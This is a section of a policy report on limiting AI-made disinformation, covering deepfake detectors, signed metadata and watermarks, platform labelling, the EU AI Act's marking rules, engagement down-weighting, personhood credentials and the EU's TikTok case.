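Other software, called media detectors, examines the picture, video or recording itself. These models learn from real and generated files to recognise traces that people may miss, such as unnatural patterns in a picture's noise. People classify only about 60% of video clips correctly, so even an imperfect detector could help.

Detectors do much worse on fakes that circulate online than on standard laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on videos, recordings and images that people had encountered online in 2024, in 52 languages. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, to not far above chance. The best commercial products did better, correctly classifying roughly four in five videos and images and nine in ten recordings,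 but were still less accurate than human forensic experts.

In 2025, researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. A detector learns to recognize the traces left by the generators whose output it was trained on, and a new generator may leave different ones. Platforms also compress uploads, which can erase faint traces.

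Detectors can still give investigators a useful lead, as one did when Lead Stories examined the fake video of a giant wave. Checking every upload automatically is much harder, because even a small error rate would produce huge numbers of false alarms.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

Provenance marking avoids some of this guesswork. The main standard for signed metadata comes from C2PA, a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works like this:

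1. A camera, editing program or generator writes a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

If both match, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the caption is true, but it could help expose a false one if the record shows that the camera took the photograph years earlier.

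The system also depends on the signer being reliable. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its cameras after a photographer showed that one model could sign a picture that wasn't made from a genuine signed original. Much more often, the record disappears because many platforms strip metadata from uploads and screenshots don't carry it over.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive some compression and cropping. Google's SynthID, for example, changes a picture in ways that people can't see but Google's software can detect. The detector can show that a file came from a participating generator, but a missing watermark does not prove that a picture is real. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo showed that software could remove many image watermarks without information about how they worked.

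Watermarking text is harder, especially in short posts. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary before each word, and the model chooses more often from one part, the favoured one. If the key divides the vocabulary in half and the model picks from the favoured half 75% of the time, a marked post of 16 words would contain about 12 favoured words, compared with about eight in an unmarked post. About 4% of unmarked posts would contain at least 12 by chance, far too many false alarms for a platform. In a 400-word article, the count would be about 300 instead of 200, which would practically never happen by chance. The watermark could therefore identify a fake news article much more reliably than one of Margaret's comments, unless someone had reworded the article.

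Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts had rejected concerns about watermarks making writing worse. Uuk also reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video to eight social platforms. The video was made with OpenAI's Sora, which attached signed metadata to it. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many viewers would miss it.

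Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Its reporters published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which labelled only 30% of them. Both tests predate the European marking rules, so the platforms may label more such posts now.

Inconsistent labeling can also mislead people about unlabeled posts. In experiments on false headlines, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some made people more likely to believe the others. A label may not undo the harm either. Clark and Lewandowsky found that deepfake confessions influenced even viewers who had read a warning.

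### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a later change to the law gave developers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the requirement now covers both old and new generators. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

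People and organisations that use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than this report does, including realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. Under the draft guidance, the duty applies even if nobody meant to deceive, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. A less intrusive notice is enough for obviously artistic or satirical work. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

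The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties but do not bind the courts. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those that don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to Stephenson Harwood. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that common technical standards were still unfinished when the December deadline passed, and that Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body to start work.

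The rules are poorly suited to covert campaigns. Foreign operators who hide their identity are unlikely to label their deepfakes, and people running open-weight models may be able to remove the models' marks. Article 50 also applies to those who make or use generators, so it does not by itself require platforms to preserve marks on uploaded files. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't address the wider threats to democracy on their own.

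In the United States, laws against political deepfakes have conflicted with legal protections for speech. California passed one law in 2024 that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material, and another that restricted who could distribute it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, was among the challengers. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. Later that month he struck down the second for violating the First Amendment. California's experience shows that a ban on deceptive fakes can easily affect satire too. Laws that require only a narrow disclosure may fare better in court.

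### Making fake popularity less useful

A platform can limit Margaret's influence on the feed without proving that she is invented, by giving less weight to reactions from accounts with little history or few trusted connections. Suppose it gives each like from a new persona account a weight of 0.02 and each like from an established resident a weight of 0.9. A hundred likes from the firm's accounts would then count as 2, and ten likes from residents would count as 9.

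X ranks posts by predicted reactions, so it would need to apply such weights when training its model and when choosing which new posts to test on strangers. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to discount synthetic engagement in ranking and payments.

If new accounts had little influence, real newcomers such as teenagers would lose out, while an operator could buy an old account. Schroeder and colleagues warn that platforms might react to swarms by relying too much on follower counts, badges and fame, which would push ordinary people out of public debate.

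Platforms can also slow a post's early spread, for example by not recommending it to strangers until someone has checked it. The false accusation against James Talarico spread within a day, so a delay of a few hours could have mattered. But it could also hold back a genuine recording of police violence. A platform could limit this harm by delaying only posts that spread unusually fast from new accounts, though many eyewitnesses have new accounts too.

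WhatsApp provides some evidence that making messages harder to forward reduces their spread. In April 2020 it stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages then fell by 70%, but this figure does not show how many of them were false.

Cutting off payments could discourage operators who make fakes for money. In March 2026, X said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without a label. A government that wants to influence an election has other sources of money, but such a rule could affect the influencers and commercial pages that spread its material.

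Platforms don't always benefit from removing fake accounts, because those accounts can inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic. They also suggest that those breaking the rules could lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

### Proving that a user is a person

A new fake account costs only cents in many countries, so some researchers want platforms to limit how many accounts one person can control. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe how an organisation could check that someone is a real person and give them a single digital credential. The person could then prove to a platform that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. Cryptography would let the platform recognise a second account opened with the same credential but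 prevent different platforms from linking that person's accounts.

The operator of a thousand personas would then need a thousand people's credentials, which he could still rent or steal. A credential also shows only that a person opened the account, not that they write its posts. Either the baker or someone the firm had paid could hand their account to an agent.

The first check creates the greatest privacy risk. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that they have not registered before. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in Spain, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected in Kenya. An organisation could check passports instead, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification.

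They also warn that real-name rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They prefer systems that verify people but let them post anonymously, with periodic checks to catch hijacked accounts. Even then, activists would have to trust that no government could force the issuer to reveal who had registered. Small subscription fees would avoid the identity check, but they would deter poor users more than a well-funded operator.

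### Platforms' duties and the TikTok case

The Digital Services Act does not prescribe any one of these measures. Article 34 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create. These risks include harm to elections and public debate, and platforms must consider how recommender systems and fake or automated accounts contribute to these risks.

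Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. It lists options such as changing the recommender system and clearly marking deepfakes. A platform could discount suspicious likes or slow new posts, but it would have to consider the effect on free expression. The broad wording allows the rules to cover new tactics, but makes it harder to tell when a platform has broken them.

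The Commission's case against TikTok, opened in December 2024 over Romania's presidential election, is an important test. TikTok later said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences that year, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

The case was still open on 8 October 2026. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Romanian journalists that officials were requesting a lot of evidence from TikTok and that the inquiry now also drew on other European elections. This may give the Commission a fuller picture of how TikTok handles elections, but it could also delay a decision about Romania.

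The European Commission's November finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" concerned mental health, not elections. An earlier preliminary finding, in February 2026, concerned addictive design. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

A final decision against TikTok over Romania could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025. At that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.
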